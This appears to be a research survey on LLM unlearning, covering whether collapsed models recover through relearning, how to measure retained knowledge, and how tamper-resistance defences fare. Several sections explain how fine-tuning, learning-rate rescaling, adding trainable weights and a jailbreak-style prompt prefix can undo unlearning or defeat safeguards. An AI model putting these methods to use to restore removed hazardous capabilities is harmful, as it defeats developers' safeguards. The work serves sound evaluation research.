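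Predicting the next token of an abstract is a weak test of reasoning, so the researchers also tested Yi-6B on two general benchmarks, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Random guessing scores 20% on CommonsenseQA.

### One collapse that training reversed and one that it didn't

The table shows the gradient-ascent runs on Yi-6B. Each cell gives the score after unlearning, then the score after relearning on the forget set.

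| Peak learning rate and requests | Forget set | Retain set | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 73.1% | 39.6% |
| 3e-6, 100 requests | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 69.5% → 73.4% | 12.3% → 39.9% |
| 5e-6, 100 requests | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 19.6% → 70.2% | 0.0% → 39.9% |
| 3e-5, 6 requests | 36.3% → 70.5% | 36.1% → 58.7% | 69.1% → 64.5% | 5.8% → 18.4% |
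| 3e-5, 100 requests | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 19.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

After a hundred requests at a learning rate of 5e-6, the model failed every test. Its remaining 9.1% on the forget set probably doesn't reflect any real ability. With the penalty for changing predictions on the retain set, the scores were exactly the same, 9.1% and 6.2%, and at 3e-5 they were 9.0% and 6.2%. Models damaged in different ways are very unlikely to score so similarly unless they all predict the same common token everywhere.

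Relearning restored this model almost completely. The recovery on GSM8K is the most informative. The model went from no correct answers to 39.9% after training on abstracts and code, which contain few, if any, grade-school word problems, so the training can't have taught it to solve them from scratch. The forget-set score rose slightly above its original value, probably because the model had just been trained on that text.

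After relearning, the model that unlearned at 3e-5 gained about two points on each set and nothing on the general tests. Before relearning, it scored almost the same on those tests as the model that recovered.

The six-request run falls between these two outcomes. After relearning, the model regained 89% of its original accuracy on the forget set of abstracts and code, but only 46% of its original GSM8K score, and its CommonsenseQA score fell. A single number for recovery would hide these differences between tasks.

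### How many steps is a request?

Xu and colleagues don't say how many texts are in a request or a batch, so the exact number of optimizer steps is unknown. Each request needs at least one step, so 100 requests took at least 100 steps and six took at least six.

A request may have taken more than one step. In a separate set of runs with a single request at a learning rate of 3e-6, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 65.4%. One AdamW step at that rate moves a weight by at most 0.000003, which can change one layer's output by only about 1%. Small changes in many layers add up, but a drop of more than 13 points would be large for a single step.

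Other evidence suggests fewer steps. The abstracts and code come from an earlier unlearning project, and a copy of that project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms lists a run whose name seems to mean 680 texts per step. If Xu and colleagues used batches that large, a whole request could fit into one step. The six-request runs may then count as few-step, but the hundred-request runs are useful here only for comparison.

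Single unlearning requests never caused Yi-6B to collapse. Across all six methods and three learning rates from 3e-6 to 5e-6, forget-set accuracy stayed at 60% or more and returned to at least 75% after relearning.

### Maths in a second model

Qwen-2.5-7B solved 80.1% of GSM8K before unlearning. All four gradient-ascent runs on maths problems reduced its score to zero, but only two of the resulting models recovered.

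| Peak learning rate | Requests | Rate × requests | GSM8K after unlearning | GSM8K after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e-6 | 6 | 0.000018 | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| 5e-6 | 6 | 0.00003 | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| 3e-5 | 6 | 0.00018 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 5e-6 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The learning rate times the number of requests sorts these runs correctly, as it did for the amount of damage to Yi-6B. But the product above which a model fails to recover differs between the two experiments. Qwen failed to recover at 0.00018, while Yi-6B recovered at 0.0005. The experiments used different models and different texts, and either could explain the difference.

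The run with six requests at 3e-5 comes closest to a few-step collapse that relearning could not repair. It covers only GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder maths problems, so it doesn't show whether Qwen also lost its other abilities. The MATH scores are also hard to interpret, because the original model got only 9.0% and unlearning with negative preference optimization at 5e-6 raised this to 24.1%. Training a model to forget maths problems is unlikely to teach it maths, so the score probably depends partly on the form of the answer.

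Other models followed the same pattern with abstracts and code. Forget-set accuracy in Qwen3-8B-Base, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B fell below 2% at both learning rates the researchers tried. All three models returned to their original accuracy or slightly above it at 6e-6, but none got back above 4% at 5e-5.

### Which text brings the abilities back?

The researchers also varied the kind and amount of relearning text. For this test they damaged Yi-6B with a hundred requests at 6e-6, which reduced its forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to zero. The table shows the model's forget-set accuracy after relearning, with the amount of text as a share of the forget set's size.

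| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored 85% of the original accuracy. Training on unrelated text restored accuracy much more slowly, but the full amount still brought back 83%. Those runs included none of the forgotten text, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to predict that text.

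When the amount of text is small, the choice of text makes a great deal of difference to accuracy. Someone who tried to repair this model with 10% as much unrelated text would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that its knowledge was gone. Xu and colleagues say in places that the choice makes little difference, but they base this on their internal measures, which moved back towards normal with all three kinds of text.

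Methods that didn't retrain the model also failed. The researchers tried rewording the input, adding a prefix meant to get around restrictions, and putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt. They also rounded the weights to four bits each, which can bring back unlearned material in some other models. Accuracy never rose above 0.03%. The model's knowledge might therefore count as erased under the prompt-based standard of *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, although a small amount of training restored most of its accuracy.

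### Measuring the damage inside the model

Xu and colleagues measured the internal damage by comparing the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text.

One group of measures uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most from one input to another. The researchers calculated the angle between the main direction before and after unlearning. They also measured how far the average activation had moved along the original model's two main directions, and combined the results into a mean distance:

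$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{(\Delta p_{i,1})^2 + (\Delta p_{i,2})^2}$$

L is the number of layers, and Δp_{i,1} and Δp_{i,2} are the movements of the average activation in layer i along the two directions. If these movements are 3 and 4, the layer contributes a distance of 5.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the relationships between inputs. For each model, the researchers made a table of how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, then measured how well the two tables agree:

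$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\operatorname{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

K_X and K_Y are the centred tables for the original and damaged models. A value of 1 means that inputs with similar activations in the original model still have similar activations in the damaged one, and a value near zero means that this structure is gone. If unlearning rotated all the activations together, the main direction would change but CKA would stay at 1, so the two kinds of measure can disagree.

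Fisher information measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. For a weight w, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the correct output:

$$F_w = \text{average of}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

All these measures changed far more in the runs that failed to recover. At a learning rate of 3e-5, gradient ascent on a hundred requests pushed CKA close to zero in most layers of Yi-6B. Fisher information fell by several orders of magnitude in the middle and later layers, so small changes to those weights had much less effect on the output. Relearning reversed neither change. After gentler runs, the measures returned to near their original values.

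Low Fisher information can't by itself explain why relearning failed. It means the gradients are small, but AdamW largely cancels out their size when it calculates a step. Small gradients could still make training harder if random variation between batches were much larger than the gradients themselves.

### Can the distance predict recovery?

In the hundred-request runs on Yi-6B, the mean distance before relearning was about 10 to 12 in the runs where the model recovered and about 133 in the one where it didn't. This distance might therefore show whether a collapsed model is worth retraining.

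The same cut-off doesn't work for other models, or even for other runs on Yi-6B. All the runs below used abstracts and code.

| Model and method | Peak learning rate | Forget set after unlearning | Mean distance | Forget set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 5e-6 | 0.0% | 2.6 | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 6e-5 | 0.0% | 33.9 | 0.2% |
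| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, negative preference optimization | 6e-5 | 20.6% | 1.3 | 43.6% |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 6e-6 | 0.0% | 31.7 | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 5e-6 | 48.4% | 40.4 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 6e-5 | 2.3% | 77.5 | 4.5% |

The two gradient-ascent runs on Llama support the idea well, since both models scored zero and only the one with the smaller distance recovered. But Llama failed to recover from a distance of 33.9, while Yi-6B recovered from 31.7 and Qwen3-14B from 40.4. This may be because the formula doesn't adjust for the usual size of a model's activations, so the same distance could be large in one model and small in another.

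Recovery also depends on the unlearning method. Negative preference optimization moved Llama's activations by a distance of only 1.3, less than in the gradient-ascent run that recovered, but relearning restored little more than half of the usual accuracy. The distance measures movement along two directions per layer, so it can miss damage in others.

The scale of the distance also depends on the kind of text. When Yi-6B unlearned the invented authors from TOFU at 3e-5, the distance was 12.0, about the same as in a run that recovered on abstracts and code, but relearning reduced it only to 11.0. The mean distance is therefore useful for comparing similar runs on one model, but it would need to be recalibrated for each model, method and kind of text.

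### How permanent is "irreversible"?

Xu and colleagues' largest relearning runs used only as much text as the forget set contained, so "irreversible" means that the model did not recover with that limited amount of training, not that the damage was permanent.

Relearning lowered the collapsed Yi-6B model's perplexity on the forget set from infinity to about 137,000, which was not enough to make the model useful. In the matching run that had included ordinary training on the retain set, it fell from infinity to about 5,300. More training might have lowered both values further, but the experiment stopped there, and accuracy had barely changed.

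The relearning rate may also have been too high. Xu and colleagues' tables list the relearned models under the same learning rates as the unlearned ones, which suggests that they tried to repair each model at the rate that had damaged it. At 3e-5, relearning itself could harm the model. After six unlearning requests using gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, Yi-6B still solved 37.8% of GSM8K, almost as much as the original model, but it solved only 7.3% after relearning. With negative preference optimization, its score fell from 24.7% to 2.0% after relearning.

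In these two cases, the retraining meant to repair the model lowered its GSM8K score more than the unlearning had. The model that collapsed after a hundred requests at 3e-5 may therefore have failed to recover partly because the learning rate in retraining was too high. Retraining the same damaged weights at 3e-6 or 5e-6 would test this.

Recovery can also be partial. The researchers tried four other unlearning methods, including one that scrambles a middle layer's activations on the unwanted text. At a learning rate of 3e-5, these methods reduced forget-set accuracy to 2–8%, and relearning raised it to 41–61%. Because the results vary this much, any boundary between reversible and irreversible forgetting is partly a matter of choice.

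Wang and colleagues tried to repair their self-destructive Llama 2 model with 62,500 steps of further training, but failed. This is stronger evidence of lasting damage than a failed short relearning run would be.

### Why lost abilities can return quickly

A model would need a great deal of data to learn arithmetic, common sense and English from scratch, so if a short fine-tuning run on abstracts restores all three, it must be repairing something they share.

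One explanation is what Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting, in which training breaks the link between a model's knowledge and the task that requires it but leaves the knowledge in place. Yi-6B's recovery on GSM8K fits this explanation well. Xu and colleagues adopted their principal-component measures from Zheng and colleagues' work.

A collapse involves more than lost task alignment. The collapsed Yi-6B model couldn't predict ordinary text at all, and five examples in the prompt didn't help. A model that had lost only the ability to apply its knowledge should still write English and might improve with a few examples. The training seems to have disrupted processing that almost every task needs, so repairing that processing restored many abilities at once.

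Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, reach a similar conclusion from much milder damage. They argue that ordinary unlearning breaks general representations, the internal patterns that a model uses for many facts. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost that fact or because it no longer represents the idea of a capital properly. They compared the weight changes for this fact with those for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and found the second fact was affected 84% as strongly. Later training on any text that uses the same general patterns can repair them, which also brings back the forgotten facts.

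This account leads to the claim that unlearning lasts mainly when it happens early in a run. Sondej and Yang divided 50 unlearning runs at the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then fine-tuned every model in the same way. Forgetting from before that point survived, while forgetting from after it was usually reversible. For a loss of 2, a rise of 0.1% is only 0.002, which would increase perplexity from 7.39 to 7.40.

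Sondej and Yang found the exact threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held in their runs, so those runs can't confirm it. Their experiments also covered only narrow sets of facts in models that still worked.

If the claim held at every level of damage, both collapsed copies of Yi-6B should have recovered, because both were far past the threshold. The failure at 3e-5 suggests that there is an upper limit as well. Forgetting may last when it barely disturbs general performance, be easy to reverse when it disrupts shared processing, and again be hard to reverse when the disruption is extreme.

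Sondej and Yang also write that repairing a disrupted model is prohibitively slow and costly. They probably mean restoring its original performance to within a fraction of a percent, which takes more training than bringing most test scores back and would explain the apparent conflict with the fast recoveries. Even the Yi-6B model that recovered remained 2.9 points below its original CommonsenseQA score.

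Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. They studied targeted unlearning, so their result doesn't indicate how long a collapsed model would take to recover.

### Repair without retraining

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair a fine-tuned model without any further training. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix it calculates the change:

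$$\Delta = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}$$

Singular value decomposition then splits this change into a sum of simple patterns, each with a size called its singular value. Abro and Tahir assume that the new skill lies in a few large patterns and that the many small ones are noise from training. For a square matrix, they keep only the patterns with a singular value above about 2.86 times the median. If the singular values were 10, 6, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the median would be 1, and they would keep the two largest patterns. They then add the patterns they kept to the original weights.

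To test the repair method, they fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven ordinary tasks, then ran the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning had lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three points and raised 55 by at least three. On average, the repair recovered 80.9% of the lost performance and kept 73.1% of the incidental gains. The repaired models also kept 97.3% of their performance on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for.

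The largest loss came when Qwen3.5-4B was trained on medical exam questions and its GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The method recovered 87.6% of the loss, bringing the score back to about 82%. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovered slightly more of this loss, 92.3%. Across all the damaged benchmarks, averaging recovered 76.3% of the loss but kept fewer of the gains.

These recoveries don't show that the damaged model still contained the abilities. The repaired weights are the original weights plus a filtered change, so the abilities could have come entirely from the original weights. Relearning is a better test of what survives, because it starts from the damaged weights alone.

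Spectral repair might also work poorly after an attack. Abro and Tahir tested it on damage from useful fine-tuning, where small patterns in the weight change seemed to do much of the harm. Gradient ascent can keep pushing the weights in the same direction, which would tend to produce large patterns. The filter would then keep the destructive part of the change and remove the noise around it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a model that collapsed under gradient ascent.

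### Restoring a saved copy

Loading an undamaged copy of the weights is far quicker than retraining, since a model with seven billion 16-bit weights is only about 14 gigabytes. But it also removes anything useful the model has learned since that copy was saved, so methods such as spectral repair can still be worthwhile.

Access to a good copy varies:

| Who needs the repair | Likely source of a good copy |
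|---|---|
| A developer with earlier checkpoints | Its own storage, unless the attacker damaged that too |
| Someone who fine-tuned a public model | A fresh download of the original |
| A customer who fine-tuned a model through an online service | The service provider, since the customer never held the weights |
| Someone who received only the damaged weights | None, unless the original is public |

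A backup helps only if it was made before the damage. An owner who notices the damage late may already have overwritten the good copy with a bad one, and damage could go unnoticed for longer in a model that still writes fluent text than in one that produces gibberish.

If a developer publishes a model's weights and later releases a version with certain material unlearned, people who downloaded the original still have that material. Unlearning can therefore keep the material only from people who never had access to the original weights.

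An attacker whose copy of a self-destructive model collapses can download it again, but the new copy contains the same trap. The attacker can try again with different training settings, but only the developer has the version without the trap, unless they have published it.

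## How can recovered ability be told from newly learned ability?

Almost any network can reach a given score with enough training, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the ability survived the damage. Yi-6B's recovery on maths after retraining on abstracts and code is convincing evidence that the ability survived, but when the retraining data resembles the test, the model may have learned the material again. To rule this out, researchers can test for knowledge that the retraining data didn't contain, or check whether recovery took less training than learning from scratch.

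### Testing facts held back from retraining

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on four fifths of those facts and tested them on the rest. They chose facts that are independent of one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. If accuracy on the held-back facts rises again, the model probably still contained them after unlearning.

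They mainly used Llama 3 8B and four-option questions on four subjects: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU topics, hazardous knowledge, and birth years of people with randomly generated names. They retrained on 628 questions and held back 157. Retraining took six passes, or about 120 steps if each batch had 32 questions, at six learning rates from 1e-7 to 3.2e-6. Their recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

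$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-back accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-back accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining, with all three unlearning methods tested. The rate is measured from zero instead of chance, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a retained share of about 80%.

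Knowledge also remained after harsher treatment. Deeb and Roger used a method that scrambles a model's internal activity, and increased its strength until accuracy on material the model should keep fell to 25%, about the level of guessing. After retraining, the model still did well on held-back event dates. Of the models this test has been used on, this one was the closest to collapse.

The result was different for the birth years, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning because the names were invented. After Gradient Difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate from retraining was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so unlearning appears to have removed most of this information. An earlier version of the experiment had found that retraining brought the birth years back, but its data listed some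 names twice with different years. A reviewer's question exposed the mistake, and the result reversed once every name was unique.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. They had only one data set of facts learned this way, but the result is a reason for caution about TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach a model about invented authors. Unlearning may look more permanent on TOFU than it would for abilities learned in pretraining.

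They also checked that the test can detect hidden knowledge. They trained birth years into the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and unlearned the years by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%. A failure to recover accuracy is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because each fact could be hidden in a different place. The test also can't measure a skill such as coding, since practising some programming problems helps with others.

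### When the test teaches the answers

Fine-tuning a model on some invented facts can help it guess others. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so a similar rise after unlearning wouldn't prove that any knowledge had survived.

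Feng and colleagues recommend putting as little new information as possible into a model during a recovery test. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) likewise requires that relearning data give no direct information about the test questions. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues cite, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on hazardous biology before unlearning, 29.9% afterward, and 62.4% after retraining on just five examples of material it was meant to keep. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

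### Counting the training saved

For broad abilities, researchers can compare the cost of repair with the cost of learning. Relearning savings are the share of training that a damaged model avoids, compared with a control that never had the ability:

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{damaged}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

Here n is the number of steps or tokens needed to reach a chosen score. If the damaged model needs 200 steps to reach 60% and the control needs 5,000, the saving is 1 − 200/5,000, or 96%. A saving near zero means the earlier learning no longer helps, and a negative saving means the damaged model learns more slowly than the control.

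The comparison also depends on the target score. If the same damaged model needed 4,500 steps to reach 65% and the control needed 6,000, the damaged model would need only 25% fewer steps. Much of the ability would have come back with little training, while the last few points needed almost as much training as before.

Psychologists have used savings to study human memory since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in 1885. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied the measure to invented facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". For each fact, one version of the model learned the correct pairing. A control version saw the name and the answer equally often but never together, and another version learned a wrong answer. All versions then trained on a stream of other facts, which removed most of the advantage from learning the correct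 pairing.

After 100 steps of that stream, Zhou retrained each version on two statements of the fact, at a learning rate of 1e-5. Averaged over five points in the first 16 steps, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 0.177 more in the version that had once learned it, which multiplies the odds by an extra 1.19. Earlier learning saved about 0.69 of a step, or 18% of the 3.7 to 4.0 steps needed to learn a completely new fact. The version trained on a wrong answer showed no such advantage, so practice with the question alone probably doesn't explain the saving.

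The percentage is rough because Zhou interpolated it from measurements at two and four steps. The study covers partial forgetting rather than collapse. Another training recipe made the versions almost indistinguishable, but it raised perplexity to about 1,900, and Zhou excluded it because the model had stopped working. It is still unknown whether single facts survive that kind of damage.

### The control decides the answer

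A saving in training steps means little without the right control. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news stories by category, then trained it to lose the ability to tell two of the categories apart. They compared how many steps three models took to learn the distinction, using the best of three learning rates from 3e-4 to 3e-3. The savings below are calculated from their step counts.

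| Starting point | Steps needed | Saving of the damaged model over this control |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 252 | – |
| Pretrained model, never taught to sort news | 75 | −236% |
| Random weights | More than 1,000 | At least 75% |

The damaged model learned much faster than a network with random weights, so something from its earlier training still helped. But it took more than three times as long as a pretrained model that had never learned to sort news, so it showed no sign of having kept that skill. The control should lack only the skill in question when the claim is about one skill, and should be a network with random weights when the claim is that a model has lost everything.

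Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared models trained with an ability to controls trained without it. In one experiment, a model with 100 million weights was trained on English and Korean, and its control on English alone. In another, the control lacked multiplication and division. They then trained the full model to imitate the control until the two models' outputs were almost identical. During 500 steps of retraining on the missing ability, the full model regained it much faster than the control learned it, at every learning rate they tried. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same control learned the ability about as slowly as the control did. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers and still differ greatly in how much of an ability remains.

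### How long does real ignorance last?

The best large controls come from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text about certain hazardous biology, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They also trained a model without the filter. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the excluded topic.

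The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about that topic, at a learning rate of 2e-5 with 16 passages per step. They report that the filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. By contrast, Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some idea of how much faster a model recovers suppressed knowledge than it learns knowledge it never had.

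O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, since it uses only about 0.05% as many tokens as pretraining. They suggest that good data may be harder to obtain than computing power, because the hazardous-knowledge data sets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to develop. Counting only the steps needed for recovery leaves out the difficulty of obtaining data.

Filtering also produces imperfect controls. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted text with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it removed was harmless. A control trained on the remaining text can lack useful material as well as the target knowledge.

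### Why recovery speed can mislead

Rosati and colleagues challenge the use of recovery speed as proof that information is gone. Their simplest example has one weight, a, and an output of ax, where x is either 1 or −1. The correct answer equals x. With a = 0, the output is always zero, whatever the correct answer is. The loss is (a − 1)²/2, so its slope at a = 0 is −1, and one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1 and solves the task. The answer returned quickly because it was easy to learn from the input, even though the weight contained no information about it. A never-trained control would show this by learning just as quickly.

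The same function can also learn at different speeds. Suppose that a model multiplies its input by ab. One small step of gradient descent changes this product by about:

$$\Delta(ab) \approx -\eta\,(a^2+b^2)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial(ab)}$$

With a = b = 1, the sum of squares is 2. With a = 8 and b = 1/8, the product is still 1, but the sum of squares is about 64, so the step changes the output about 32 times as much. In a language model's attention layers, you can similarly multiply one matrix by a number and divide another by it without changing any output.

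Rosati and colleagues tried this on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They then trained every model for 293 steps on questions about the excluded topic at a learning rate of 2.5e-4.

| Model | Multiplier | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

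Rescaling the filtered model let it match the unfiltered one on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, but that goes further than the experiment supports. The rescaled filtered model was still six points behind on held-out questions, although with only 100 of them the gap could be noise. The training was also far shorter than the 10,000-step runs and used multiple-choice questions instead of documents. The experiment does show that recovery speed measured with a single optimizer and learning rate is not a reliable measure of what a model has lost.

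### Can a developer remove the gradients?

If recovery depends on gradients, a developer might try to make an ability unrecoverable by removing them. *An idea for removing knowledge from models*, a short forum post that reports no test of the method, proposes training a model to minimise the size of the gradient on an unwanted task, so that fine-tuning would have no useful direction to follow.

Rosati and colleagues tested the effect of shrinking gradients, but not the proposed training method. They froze the weights of Pythia-160M, attached a small trainable matrix that began at zero, and multiplied its input by a factor s, which shrinks the gradient in proportion to s. At a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the model took a median of one step to recover with s = 1. The median rose to 31 steps with s = 0.0625 and 306 with s = 0.02. With s = 0.015, the model did not recover within 500 steps.

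An attacker can cancel the effect by dividing the learning rate by s², which multiplies the rate by 2,500 when s = 0.02. Only a gradient of exactly zero blocked training completely, and an attacker may be able to undo even that. If the output is abx and both a and b are zero, neither weight has a gradient, but manually changing a to 0.01 gives b a gradient.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a related defence, which inserts a layer meant to block gradients from selected harmful data while leaving the model's output unchanged. It assumes that an attacker can't easily remove the layer. Deeb and Roger note that training a small set of added weights can get around TAR, the defence that *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced. They also tested RepNoise, which adds noise to harmful representations. After they tried many learning rates and training lengths, the RepNoise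 model did as well on held-back facts as the original model did after fine-tuning. A failed repair may therefore mean only that the chosen training settings were unsuitable.

### The missing control for general ability

Filtering the training data can produce a control for a narrow topic because most text doesn't mention it. Grammar, common sense and basic reasoning appear in almost every document, so removing every example of them would leave nothing to train on. The only clean control for general language ability is a randomly initialized network trained from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes such retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models.

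Removing one ability for good can cost almost as much. Lee and colleagues mixed random noise into an unlearned model's weights, then trained it to imitate the version without noise:

$$\theta_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is a set of random weights, α controls how much of the old model remains, and β scales the noise. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. Most of that compute goes to repairing the abilities the developer wants to keep. Destroying every ability would take much less, since setting α = 1 and β = 1 would replace every weight with a random number in a single operation.

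Researchers don't always need to finish training the control. If a damaged model reaches a target score in 200 steps and a network with random weights still hasn't reached it after 5,000, the damaged model needed at least 96% fewer steps. Some developers publish checkpoints from their pretraining runs, which could provide another rough comparison, although the training data and learning rates would differ from those used in the repair.

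### How to report permanence

A claim that damage is permanent should come with the cost of every attempted repair:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Scores on several tests throughout retraining, for the damaged model and a control | Some abilities may return quickly while others have to be learned again |
| The source of the repair data and its overlap with the tests | Retraining can teach the answers |
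| Training compute as a share of pretraining | "No recovery" after a tiny share is weak evidence of erasure |
| Results at several learning rates, with the optimizer and the weights it could change | A poor setting can prevent recovery or cause new damage |

For full fine-tuning of the same model, the share of tokens closely approximates the share of compute. Wang and colleagues used 500,000 examples, counting repeats, to try to repair their collapsed Llama 2 model. Assuming 200 tokens per example, that is 100 million tokens, or 0.005% of the two trillion Meta used to pretrain Llama 2. The result would then be reported as "no clear recovery after about 0.005% of pretraining compute, at one learning rate".
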